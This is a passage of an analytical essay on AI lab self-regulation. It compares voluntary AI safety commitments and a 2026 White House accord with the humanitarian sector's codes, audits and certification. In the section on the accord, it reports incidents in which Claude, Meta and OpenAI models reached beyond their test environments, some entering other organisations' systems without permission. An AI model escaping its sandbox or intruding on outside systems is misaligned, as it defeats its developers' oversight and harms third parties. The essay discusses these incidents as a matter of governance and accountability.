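# What the humanitarian sector's self-regulation record predicts for voluntary AI lab commitments

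## The voluntary promises of aid agencies and of AI companies

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges an organisation to make. Aid agencies, meaning the charities and Red Cross bodies that bring water, food, shelter and medical care to people in wars and disasters, have made such promises jointly since 1994. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have done so since 2023. Both groups started with a signed text and no means of checking whether signatories kept to it. The aid agencies then spent thirty years adding technical standards, complaint procedures, outside auditors and reviews of one another. Over the same years they had a string of abuse scandals. The best documented concerns the conduct of Oxfam staff in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. AI companies did not jointly promise to hire external auditors until September 2026, when six firms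 signed an accord at the White House.

Aid agencies have a much longer record of voluntary promises than AI companies, so their record may help predict how the AI promises will fare. The comparison may hold only in part, because aid agencies and AI companies differ in who funds them, whom they compete with and what information they keep confidential.

Some terms apply to both histories. A signatory is an organisation that has signed a code or commitment. The sponsor is the body that runs a voluntary scheme, sets its rules and decides on any sanctions. Affected people are those whom an organisation's work reaches or harms; in aid, they are the recipients and their communities. A complaint channel lets affected people report harm and get an answer. Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing by someone who works for the organisation. Safeguarding is aid workers' term for an agency's work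 to prevent and answer abuse by its own staff and partners. Peer accountability means that organisations in one sector check, inform or sanction one another.

### Aid agencies since 1994

The first joint text was a Code of Conduct for disaster relief, which Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies share with NGOs. (NGOs, or non-governmental organisations, are here charities such as Oxfam or Save the Children.) A group of the largest agencies wrote it with the International Committee of the Red Cross and published it in 1994. It has ten principles. Signatories promise to give aid on the basis of need alone, to keep it free of political and religious aims, to avoid becoming instruments of any government's foreign policy, and to involve recipients in running programmes. Under the ninth principle, they hold themselves accountable to the people they help and to their donors.

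To join, an agency sends a form to the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies in Geneva, which keeps the list. Several hundred organisations have joined. They file no reports afterwards, and nobody inspects them. According to the text, its only enforcement is the will of each organisation that accepts it.

The same year brought the genocide in Rwanda and the flight of more than a million people into neighbouring countries. Cholera killed tens of thousands of them in the camps around Goma, in Zaire. A very large number of NGOs came to help, some of them expert and others completely incapable of the work. Donor governments and aid organisations commissioned a joint evaluation of the response, led by Denmark and published in 1996. The evaluation praised much of the work but concluded that some NGOs had behaved so unprofessionally that they may have added to the loss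 of life. It called for common standards and a firmer way of holding agencies to them.

The agencies launched the Sphere Project in 1997 to set standards for their work. Its handbook, issued in a trial edition in 1998 and in full in 2000, set numerical standards for a decent response: at least 15 litres of water per person per day, no more than 20 people per toilet, and about 3.5 square metres of covered floor per person. These standards were more concrete than anything in the 1994 code, and an outsider could now check by measuring whether a camp met them. But Sphere had no list of signatories and no auditors, and it imposed no consequences on agencies that missed the figures.

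After Rwanda, a group of British agencies pursued enforcement separately by exploring the idea of an ombudsman, an independent official to whom disaster survivors could complain about the charities serving them. After field trials, the organisers concluded that a single ombudsman would not work across so many countries, and in 2003 they instead founded a membership body, the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership. Its members had to tell affected people what they could expect, give them a say, and run a complaint channel for them. People could also complain about a member to the Partnership. From 2007 the Partnership offered pass-or-fail certification, for which auditors visited an agency's head office and a sample of its field sites. Only a small minority of the sector ever applied.

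By then field staff had several overlapping codes to follow, including one from People In Aid on how agencies should manage their own employees. After two years of consultation, the codes' sponsors merged much of this material into the Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS), published in December 2014. The Partnership and People In Aid merged in 2015 to form the CHS Alliance, which is now the standard's main sponsor. Sphere remains a separate organisation with its own handbook.

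The standard has nine commitments, all addressed to people in crisis. In the 2024 revision they are, in shortened form, that these people:

1. can exercise their rights and take part in decisions that affect them;
2. get timely and effective support that fits their needs;
3. are better prepared for future crises;
4. get support that does not harm people or the environment;
5. can safely report concerns and complaints and have them addressed;
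6. get support that agencies coordinate with one another;
7. get support that improves with feedback and learning;
8. deal with respectful, competent and well-managed staff and volunteers;
9. can expect agencies to manage resources ethically.

The revision moved participation from fourth place to first and cut down the number of detailed requirements. Complaints stayed fifth.

### Three ways to check an agency against the standard

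Anyone may adopt the Core Humanitarian Standard and say so. An agency that wants to show how well it meets the standard has three options, which differ in who scores the agency and what can happen afterwards.

In a self-assessment, an agency's staff gather policies and records, survey colleagues and partner organisations, talk to some of the communities they serve, and score the agency on each requirement. Under the 2014 text, scores ran from 0 to 4, and a 3 meant the agency met the requirement. The agency then sends the result and an improvement plan to the CHS Alliance, which looks over the file but does not repeat the work in the field.

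In independent verification, an outside auditor scores the agency. One organisation, the Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative in Geneva, has done nearly all of this work. The founders set it up in 2015 as a body separate from the Alliance. Its auditors read the agency's documents, interview managers, and sample country programmes, where they speak with staff and affected people. They report the agency's weaknesses and later check whether it has improved. There is no pass mark, so an agency with poor scores can stay in the process as long as it keeps working to improve them.

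Certification uses the same kind of audit and ends in a decision on whether to grant the certificate. A serious failure to meet a requirement blocks the certificate. The auditors set a deadline for fixing lesser failures. They return periodically while the certificate is valid, and the Initiative can suspend or withdraw it. The Initiative publishes summaries of its audits, so donors and journalists can see at least an outline of the findings.

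Agencies pay for their own audits, though a subsidy fund helps smaller ones. No general law requires an aid agency to choose any of the three options. Some donor governments accept a certificate in place of part of their own checks, which gives agencies that depend on government grants a reason to seek one.

### AI companies since 2023

The AI companies' history is shorter, and politics has interrupted it more. On 21 July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight promises at the White House under President Biden. They would test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, and share information about risks with governments and with each other. They would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated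 sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research social harms, and use AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. The text had no deadlines, and the government appointed nobody to check on progress.

Within a week of the promise, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day). In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that turned part of the promise into a duty by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. The duty lasted about fifteen months, until Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In June 2026 he signed a new order with a voluntary version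 of government review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the reversal as a full circle in 17 months.

Meanwhile some labs had begun to publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their models for dangerous abilities and for what the lab does when a model crosses a threshold. A model crosses a typical threshold if it could give someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon. If tests suggest that it could, the lab must tighten its security and its filters before going further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months.

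At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to have a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several more joined later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below their own thresholds, which was a far stronger promise than any from 2023. Most of the large labs did publish a framework, and studies have counted how well signatories kept the various promises. Each company writes its own thresholds, decides when a model has reached them, and can amend its framework when it likes.

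### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence because, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump had ordered federal agencies that same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

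Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI now belongs to SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), and later government statements list SpaceX instead.

The text was written quickly. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted it himself. It also reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, attended the White House meeting but did not sign this time.

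The accord followed a run of security incidents, and its wording reflects them. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their tests. An Indian news-agency report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reproduces most of the accord's text, in which each company promises "four layers of controls and audits".

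The innermost layer is internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models must not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team with the power to check that these controls work and to get faults fixed. The third is an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the same controls. A committee of independent board members oversees all three layers. It receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

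The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that until then they will carry out the steps whether or not anyone requires it.

Nobody can enforce the White House's AI safety accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices broken promises to consumers. The companies also appear free to pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

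Even the people in the room disagreed about the document. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to treat the matter as more or less settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei, at least in words; Duball quotes him as saying that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do".

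The accord had no deadlines in September. They were set on 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

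The January deadline also applies to the board committee, but in softer language. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditing firm on 31 December, even if the firm has not yet examined any models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the statement also does not define the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, set a date for putting the safeguards fully into practice, or state a penalty for missing a deadline. The task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group founded in 2023.

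### Which AI promises now have law behind them

Three legal instruments make some of the companies' earlier promises binding, mainly those on safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them covers the White House accord itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The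 state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. However, each company writes its own framework, and the act does not require it to hire an external auditor.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian law. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline.

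Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but the duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act and apply whether or not they sign. Signing is a recognised way of showing compliance. Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies with the most capable models write a framework, assess risks before release, bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The duties have applied since August 2025. The act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine these companies from 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

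The United States has no federal law of this kind. OpenAI proposed one in June 2026 under a plan it called "reverse federalism". *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) summarises the plan as writing recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and at the end of September Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and that its attempts to override the states' AI rules had still not succeeded.

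### The two sets of instruments side by side

The table pairs each humanitarian instrument with the closest equivalent that AI companies had in place or had promised by early December 2026. A blank means nothing comparable exists. Some pairs match only loosely. For example, Sphere's figures are the same for every agency, while each AI lab chooses its own thresholds.

| Humanitarian instrument | Nearest AI equivalent |
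|---|---|
| Code of Conduct (1994) | White House commitments (2023) and Seoul commitments (2024) |
| Sphere minimum standards | Safety frameworks |
| Complaint channel for affected people | Public reporting of incidents to California's emergency services office, with no right to an answer |
| Complaints to the sponsor about a member | |
| Core Humanitarian Standard | Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice |
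| Self-assessment | Internal controls and checking team under the White House accord |
| Independent verification | External auditor under the White House accord |
| Certification that an auditor can withdraw | |

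## Theory: when members keep a voluntary scheme's rules, and how far AI companies resemble aid agencies

### Voluntary schemes as clubs

A donor government cannot watch an aid agency run a refugee camp. It relies on the agency's reports and perhaps a few days' visit by an official, and a careful agency and a careless one can write much the same report. Gugerty and Prakash, in *Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits*, treat codes and certificates as a response to this problem and call such schemes accountability clubs. Members accept rules about how they run themselves, and in return they may use the club's name, which donors may trust more than an agency's own word. Prakash and Gugerty (2010), in *Trust but Verify?*, describe the same problem in principal-agent terms. The donor is the principal, and the agency is an agent that can drift from what the donor wanted because the donor sees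 so little of its work.

Matthew Potoski and Prakash had already applied the idea to firms, mainly to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard under which outside auditors certify factories. Member firms and charities alike pay fees and put in effort to share in a joint reputation.

That reputation is easy to spoil. If the sponsor admits anyone who signs, poor performers have the most to gain from joining, because the club's name hides their record. Economists call this adverse selection. If the sponsor never checks on members, they can keep the name and skip the work, a problem known as moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds a third problem, free riding. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others. Jennifer Nash, who studied the codes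 of American trade associations, observes that they appear in industries the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Aid agencies were close to that position after the Goma camps.

Club theorists rank schemes from weak to strong. Deloffre (2016), in *Global accountability communities*, summarises a weak club as one that asks for little beyond what the law and donors already require and lets members pledge adherence with hardly any verification. The 1994 Code of Conduct fits that description. Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash (2016) point out in *Regulation by Reputation* that a stronger club's monitoring and sanctions make membership more expensive. Far more agencies signed the code than ever sought the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership's certificate.

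### When a member keeps a costly rule

The theory's account of compliance resembles the economics of crime. A member keeps a costly rule when

**chance of detection × loss on detection > cost of keeping the rule**

The loss is what the member loses because outsiders found out it broke the rule, such as grants, contracts, money paid in fines, or staff who resign. The cost is the cost of following the rule minus any benefit the rule itself brings the member, so a rule that saves money needs no enforcement.

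In an invented example, an AI company has promised to let outsiders test each model before release. The test delays sales and costs the company $10 million. If the company skips it, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone finds out, which would cost the company $100 million in cancelled contracts. The expected loss from skipping the test is $5 million, half the cost of the test, so the company skips it.

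| Invented case | Chance of detection | Loss on detection | Expected loss | Cost of keeping the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $100m | $5m | $10m | Breaks it |
| Better detection | 15% | $100m | $15m | $10m | Keeps it |
| Larger loss | 5% | $300m | $15m | $10m | Keeps it |
| Both, but a rival is about to launch | 15% | $300m | $45m | $50m | Breaks it |

Tripling the chance of detection has the same effect as tripling the loss. If the loss is $100 million, the company complies only when the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the loss has to be above $200 million. If nobody can ever find out, no penalty is large enough to make the company comply. In the last row, the chance of detection and the loss are both at their higher values, but the company still breaks its promise because a rival's launch has made delay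 so expensive. A company may therefore keep a promise for several years while competition is quiet, then break it when a rival launches, which is when the promise matters most.

The condition leaves out the damage that one company's breach does to the others. Suppose news of the skipped test also cost the rest of the industry $400 million in sales. The company that skipped the test would have no reason to count that loss, but its competitors would, and so they would have a reason to monitor the company.

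### Members who learn what they owe one another

Deloffre explains aid agencies' self-regulation as a process of social learning, in which detection and loss play little part. This explanation belongs to the constructivist school in political science, which holds that people form their interests and identities partly by dealing with one another. Deloffre reconstructed how the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership came to write its rules and found that working on a common standard led the agencies to a shared idea of what accountability required of them.

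Donors learned alongside the agencies. The project that became the Partnership had 13 members, including the Danish and British governments' aid departments as well as Oxfam, CARE and World Vision. Club theory treats donors as the audience for a signal, but in this project they worked with the agencies while the rules took shape, and Deloffre found that important donors changed their own understanding of accountability in the process. Club theory also has trouble explaining why NGOs have written hundreds of codes, since many are poorly designed as signals to donors: nobody enforces them and few donors could name them.

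The two accounts overlap. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), list three ways an industry body might change its members' conduct without formal penalties. It can embarrass laggards in front of their peers, spread new values, or pass on techniques that save members money. Embarrassment is another loss a member suffers when caught breaking the rules, and a technique that pays for itself lowers the cost of compliance, so only the spread of values requires the constructivist account.

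A researcher could tell the accounts apart by looking at how members behave when nobody could detect a breach. A member that follows rules only when it benefits will cut corners, while one that has absorbed the rule will mostly keep it. The speed of change would also help, because tighter audits should change a calculating member's behaviour almost at once, whereas values should spread over years of meetings and staff training. The cleanest test would be to see which agencies let their standards slip after a donor stopped rewarding certificates, since agencies that believed in the rules would carry on. Deloffre's evidence concerns how agencies and donors agreed on a standard, so it cannot show whether the standard changed how staff treated people in camps.

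### Responsible Care: a code without inspectors

The American chemical industry provided an unusually good test, because its larger plants had to report toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners had adopted the industry's code. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the middle of the decade. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, created the code, called Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

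Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company had to run programmes to cut waste but set its own target, much as AI labs now write their own safety thresholds. Every year the chief executive submitted a signed self-assessment. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", required no outside check and had expelled nobody for poor performance.

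King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the scheme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as club theory implies, because they had more reputation to protect. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox found no later increase in dirtier firms joining, so the adverse selection was present from the start.

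In the simplest comparison, members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that membership did no measurable good. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that the code had not caused.

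One weakness of the study is that firms chose whether to join. Some may have signed up because they expected trouble in cutting pollution and wanted help, which would make the scheme look less effective than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using circumstances at a firm's other plants to predict a plant's membership. If local pressure in New Jersey pushes a company to join, for example, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The paper covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution intensity. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable plants, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6 per cent. Both studies cover the years before 2002,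 when the scheme still had no third-party certification.

These results also bear on the constructivist account. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could coach and shame the laggards. The US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, repeated a view that such peer pressure explained Responsible Care's success. The emissions data show no such success, but they cover only one of the things the codes dealt with. Accident planning or the handling of chemicals in transit may have improved without affecting these figures.

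### INPO: inspectors, insurers and a regulator

American nuclear operators built a much stronger club. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its premise was that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison telling his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

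INPO inspects every nuclear site about once every two years. According to the National Commission, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then reports its findings. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry. INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. One executive called it "management by embarrassment". INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 66 sites, or $1.5 million a site, and it pays its staff industry salaries so that they know as much as the people they inspect.

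The industry's mutual insurer charges plants with better INPO grades less, and a utility that left INPO would risk losing its cover. Under US law, as Reddy describes, every operator also owes extra premiums towards the damage after a major accident, whoever caused it. The law thus makes each operator pay for some of the harm that the company in the example above left out of its calculations.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they had found staff asleep on the job. Letters and repeat visits achieved little. The commission eventually ordered the plant to close, an INPO panel harshly criticized the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO did not need to expel the company, and by 2007 it had never suspended a member.

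Plant performance improved a great deal between the early 1980s and 2007, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

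This is weaker evidence of cause than the chemical studies. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers that put plants under fewer and more experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The system did not catch everything, either. INPO itself counts the corrosion of a reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, which it reported on in 2002, as a failure of safety culture. Still, INPO had what Responsible Care lacked, and the results differ in the direction the compliance condition implies.

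INPO's history also gives a reason to question the usual demand that auditors publish their findings. At first INPO circulated its plant reports throughout the industry. The utilities' chief executives worried about how the reports might reflect on them, and the inspectors softened their language. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and the inspectors became franker. This suggests that the secrecy the White House accord appears to allow need not make the accord fail, provided that someone who can impose a loss, such as an insurer or a regulator, sees the grade. So far the accord gives no such outsider a right to see it.

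### Where the aid record is too gloomy a guide

Six companies signed the accord, whereas several hundred aid agencies backed the 1994 code. Collective action is easier in small groups because one or two members may value the shared reputation enough to contribute more than their share, and because everyone can see who is shirking. The aid record is therefore too pessimistic a guide to AI companies on this point. But the advantage lasts only while the important companies remain members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the nine are Silicon Valley start-ups founded after the Three Mile Island accident. AI has newcomers too, and an accident at a company outside the accord would also damage the signatories.

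People harmed by an AI product can often speak up more easily than aid recipients can. A family in a camp may depend for food on the agency it would be complaining about, and may live a day's drive from the nearest journalist. An AI user can usually post about a fault or switch to a rival, and some can sue. The aid record therefore again gives too pessimistic a prediction for faults that ordinary users notice. This reasoning does not apply to the dangers for which labs wrote their safety frameworks. A hospital whose computers go down in a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, and people cannot report harm from a disaster before it happens.

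Some AI promises now have more legal backing than the Core Humanitarian Standard. The aid record is therefore too pessimistic a guide to safety frameworks and incident reports, but how much too pessimistic depends on the size of the penalty. California's maximum for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company under its act's main duties, which is close to nothing in the compliance condition. The European Union's maximum is more serious, at €300 million for a firm with a turnover of €10 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) disputes the common assumption that voluntary commitments lack enforcement and argues for wider duties of care. A court might well hold a company to its own published framework after an accident, but a company deciding today whether to skip a test would have to guess whether a court would do so.

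The accord has no such law behind it, so on this point the aid record neither understates nor overstates its prospects. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that without outside assurance the minimum standard for AI safety consists of developers' own promises. RAND, the research institute, has outlined several alternatives, from government-enforced standards to an industry consortium that certifies companies. The consortium would need some distance from the industry's lobbying. INPO does no lobbying, but in the oil industry the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation, and an industry representative told the National Commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

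The aid record is too pessimistic a guide to AI companies' promises about released products, and too optimistic a guide to their promises about conduct inside the labs. Aid workers' misconduct often happens where no outsider is present, whereas anyone can probe a released AI model, and thousands of people do. But much of what the companies promise concerns things outsiders cannot see, such as how they guard model weights, what they do with a model before release, and whether they acted on a worrying test result. Even an auditor with full access to a lab has a harder job than an aid auditor, who can weigh a food ration or count latrines. In its commentary on OpenAI's plan for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that experts have no agreed way to measure several of the main dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons.

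### Where the aid record is too hopeful a guide

Aid agencies compete for grants and donations, but they seldom lose them to a rival by running a complaint channel or taking longer to check recruits. An AI company that delays a model for a month may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. This higher cost of compliance makes the aid record too optimistic a guide to whether AI companies will keep their commitments.

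INPO succeeded partly because its members lacked this pressure. State regulators set most utilities' prices in the early years, so an owner gained little from running a plant past its safe limits. Taylor and Wolak worried about what would happen once plants sold into open markets. A reactor costs about $15 to run for each megawatt-hour it produces, and the usual price was $50 to $60, but in Texas in the summer of 2011 it reached $3,000. On such a day, an owner who doubts a reactor's safety has a strong financial incentive to keep running it. An AI company racing its competitors to release a model faces similar pressure to ignore safety doubts fairly often.

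Funding is also harder to withdraw from AI companies than from aid agencies. A handful of governments pay for a large part of humanitarian work, and they can suspend a grant after a scandal or require a certificate before awarding one. AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Investors gain from speed, at least until an accident, and for most customers the product works just as well if the developer skipped a safety test. No insurer plays the role in AI that the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. Some large customers, especially governments, could take on that role, but the accord does not commit them to it. For this reason too, predictions based on the aid record are too optimistic about AI companies.

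The "hostage" logic may be weaker as well. Voters could live without nuclear power because electricity comes from many sources, and the operators knew it. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have less to fear from a rival's failure, and so less reason to police each other, because people regard finance as essential. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman shut the programme down in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Governments that see AI as a source of growth and military strength seem more likely to treat it like banking than like nuclear power.

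The last difference is whether anyone can undo the harm. Abuse by an aid worker can harm a person for life, but the sector has survived its scandals and learned from them. Most of its rules exist because an earlier failure became public. AI companies will learn from their smaller failures in the same way, but nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen or published, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the concerns that more capable systems raise.

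Deterrence also fails for disasters this large. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost society a hundred times the company's value than one that would only bankrupt it. The aid sector improves through scandal, so its record is a poor model for risks of this size and gives the most false hope about them.

### The case for choosing a different precedent

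A sceptic could still reject the comparison because the two sectors break their promises in different ways. In the aid scandals, individual workers abused people against their employer's rules, usually far from head office. An AI company that skips a test or ignores its own threshold does so because senior managers chose to. Aid agencies' failure to control field staff may therefore be weak evidence of whether AI executives will keep their word under commercial pressure. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power instead, and are fairly hopeful about what industry safety bodies can do for AI.

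The sceptic is right about the abuse itself, but aid agencies also promised to handle reports of abuse properly. Once a report reaches head office, managers have to decide whether to investigate, what to tell donors and the regulator, and whether to warn the accused person's next employer, knowing that candour may cost the agency money. An AI company executive who learns that a model has failed a dangerous-capability test faces much the same decision.

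The other precedents are also imperfect, because outsiders could measure what those industries did. Chemical plants reported their emissions by the pound, and a reactor either shuts down or keeps running. Outsiders have no comparable measure for most of what AI companies promise, or for how aid agency staff treat the people in a camp. Aid is therefore the closer match on the chance of detection, while the chemical industry is a better guide to the cost of compliance among competing firms. The rate at which aid agencies broke their promises will not carry over to AI companies, but the kinds of promise they tended to keep, and the kinds they neglected when nobody was checking, may well carry over.

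## Studies of whether signatories kept their promises

Most research on which promises signatories keep relies on their published documents, their answers to questionnaires and interviews with their staff. Such studies are easy to carry out because researchers do not need permission to enter a camp or a laboratory, and they provide most of what outsiders know about AI companies' compliance. Their main weakness is that researchers cannot tell whether a signatory kept a promise in private or ignored it.

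### The 1994 code after ten years

Dorothea Hilhorst, a disaster researcher at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, studied the 1994 Code of Conduct over several years. Hilhorst (2001) reviewed the aid sector's quality projects for a conference at the Dutch foreign ministry and compared ways of improving aid. A journal article with the same title followed in 2002. For the code's tenth anniversary in 2004, when it had 304 signatories, the Wageningen researchers surveyed 115 representatives of signatory organisations and interviewed others about how they used the code.

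Hilhorst summarised the survey answers in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Dead or alive?*, and a 2005 journal article, *Dead letter or living document?*, considered the code's value amid arguments over neutrality and the Western bias of aid. Staff were fond of the code and learned about it in induction courses and other training, but they seldom used it and rarely mentioned it when planning programmes or negotiating access to war zones. Some said their colleagues had absorbed the principles so fully that nobody needed to quote them. That may be true, and it is what the constructivist account would predict, but a survey cannot confirm it because people who follow a principle give the same answer as people who merely approve of it.

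The code's wording made compliance hard to judge. Signatories promise that they "shall endeavour" to do things, and the articles can conflict. For example, one article calls for respecting local custom, which may put women last in the food queue, while another calls for giving aid on the basis of need alone.

The European Commission's humanitarian office made signing the code a condition of funding, but the code set no minimum requirements for signatories, and the International Federation, which kept the list, had no power to remove agencies from it. An agency could therefore sign to qualify for grants and change nothing, so the number of signatories is poor evidence of the code's effect.

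The code proved more useful when outsiders applied it. The Disasters Emergency Committee, which runs joint appeals for British charities, used it to evaluate the response to the 2001 earthquake in Gujarat, India. Tony Vaux, one of the evaluators, reported that it was a more effective and challenging tool than they had expected. Hilhorst's respondents broadly agreed that the articles should bind signatories, that signatories should report on themselves, and that recipients should be able to use the code to complain. Agencies were slower to submit to such checks than to endorse them. A decade later, only 17 of the 91 members of the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership held its full certificate, according to *Reversing the Telescope* (Crack, 2014).

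### Reporting to a review panel

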